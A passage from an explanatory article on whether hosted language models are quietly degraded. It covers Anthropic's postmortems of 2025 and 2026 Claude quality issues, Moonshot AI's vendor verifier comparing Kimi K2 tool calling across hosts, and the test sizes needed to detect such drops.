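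The same system card describes a more direct reduction, though its purpose was not to save compute. Anthropic first launched a safeguard that modified Claude's capabilities while the model ran, to restrict its use for developing other language models. Early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with one that forwards requests to a less capable model. Public records of an operator deliberately weakening a hosted model are rare.

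### Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

Users have twice reported that Claude had become worse, and many suspected Anthropic was saving compute. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, denies that the company ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and blames three bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, blames three changes to its coding assistant and related products and says the underlying service was unaffected.

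| Period | What went wrong | Saving involved |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | None |
| August–September 2025 | Some servers gave high probability to wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | A speed optimization caused the error |
| August–September 2025 | A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens returned wrong results | The search was a shortcut |
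| March–April 2026 | The default effort fell from high to medium | Shorter waits and fewer tokens |
| March–April 2026 | A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | The company meant to do this once, to make resuming old sessions cheaper |
| April 2026 | An instruction told the model to keep its text short | Fewer tokens |

Anthropic says none of these was a response to heavy demand. But five of the six came from attempts to save time or computation.

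The search error shows how a numerical shortcut can go wrong. Some of the operations that chose the next token used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the best token was sometimes dropped. Engineers worked around this in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a deeper fault in the approximate search that appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. They switched to an exact search, moved some operations to 32 bits and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

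In both years users noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. In 2025 this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Some of the damage was probably also hard to see in average scores. Misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. If each misrouted answer had scored ten points lower, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points even in that hour. But about 30% of the coding assistant's users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

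In 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluations on its live systems. In 2026 the instruction to write less still passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one test appeared only in a broader set of evaluations. The company then promised to run a broad set of tests on every such change, and to use gradual rollouts and a waiting period for anything that might sacrifice quality.

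LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain. The criticism is fair for the bug and the later instruction, but Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in the product. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at that setting. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and Anthropic reversed it after five weeks. Anthropic's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only in a narrow sense, because the model stayed the same but did less work by default.

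### One model at many hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can host them. After complaints about faulty tool calls, it sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those of its own service. *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports how closely each host's model matches Moonshot's on when to call a tool, using an F1 score that penalizes both missed and unwanted calls. It also reports the share of calls in the required format.

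Even Moonshot's own service agreed with itself only about 84% of the time on the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, because the model picks tokens partly at random. The company therefore set 80% as a pass. These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls made | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
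| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

Since function calling is one of the first abilities to fail in a cut network, low scores like these might mean that a host is saving compute, but one of the rows has a different explanation. vLLM is an open program for running models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first test that produced only 218 valid calls. The program left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, turned empty messages into stray text, and rejected calls whose labels lacked an expected prefix. Fixing these faults raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 without using more compute. The remaining failures included calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's own service prevents by restricting the tokens the model can produce. Five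 other deployments had 72–73% of their calls in valid format, so they may have lacked the same restriction.

Moonshot's 2026 replacement for this test also checks for real compute savings. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant share of the odd scores came from wrong settings for random sampling. The new version has six tests. One is a mathematics competition with very long answers, intended to reveal damage from storing weights with fewer bits that does not show up in short tests. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. The company has promised a public ranking of hosts.

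### Budgets, tests and notice

Users can rely on a reduced service only if they know what they are getting, which requires a stated budget and not just the name of a setting. Anthropic documents that Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort where earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so requests that don't specify a level now run one level lower. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same level produces a different amount of reasoning than on the previous version. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* describes a good rule for hosts, which is to reject a request if the model does not support the requested level instead of quietly changing it.

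Each permitted budget also needs its own test on the tasks that matter to the user. Testing only the smallest budget is not enough, because a model can do worse with eight blocks removed than with 12. The tests must also be large. If each version gets separate questions, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five takes about 2,900 questions per version. The tests should also include tasks that were not used for tuning. Martin describes a customer-support system that an automated search moved to a cheaper model at low effort. The new setup scored 98.9% on the tickets used for tuning and 90.5% on 14 new ones. The original setup scored 78.6% on the new tickets, but 14 is a small sample.

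When a service tells users about a change, they can report problems against it. In 2026, three changes reached different groups of Claude users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many complaints came from lower effort and how many from a bug.

Published reports do not settle whether services cut quality when demand is high. Anthropic specifically denies doing so and describes its bugs in detail, but outsiders cannot inspect its servers. Moonshot's comparison reports results from a single date, so it would not reveal a host that cuts quality only at busy hours. Checking for this would require sending the same prompts at busy and quiet times for weeks. Even a clear difference would not show whether the host had skipped layers, lowered precision, shortened the reasoning or switched to another model.
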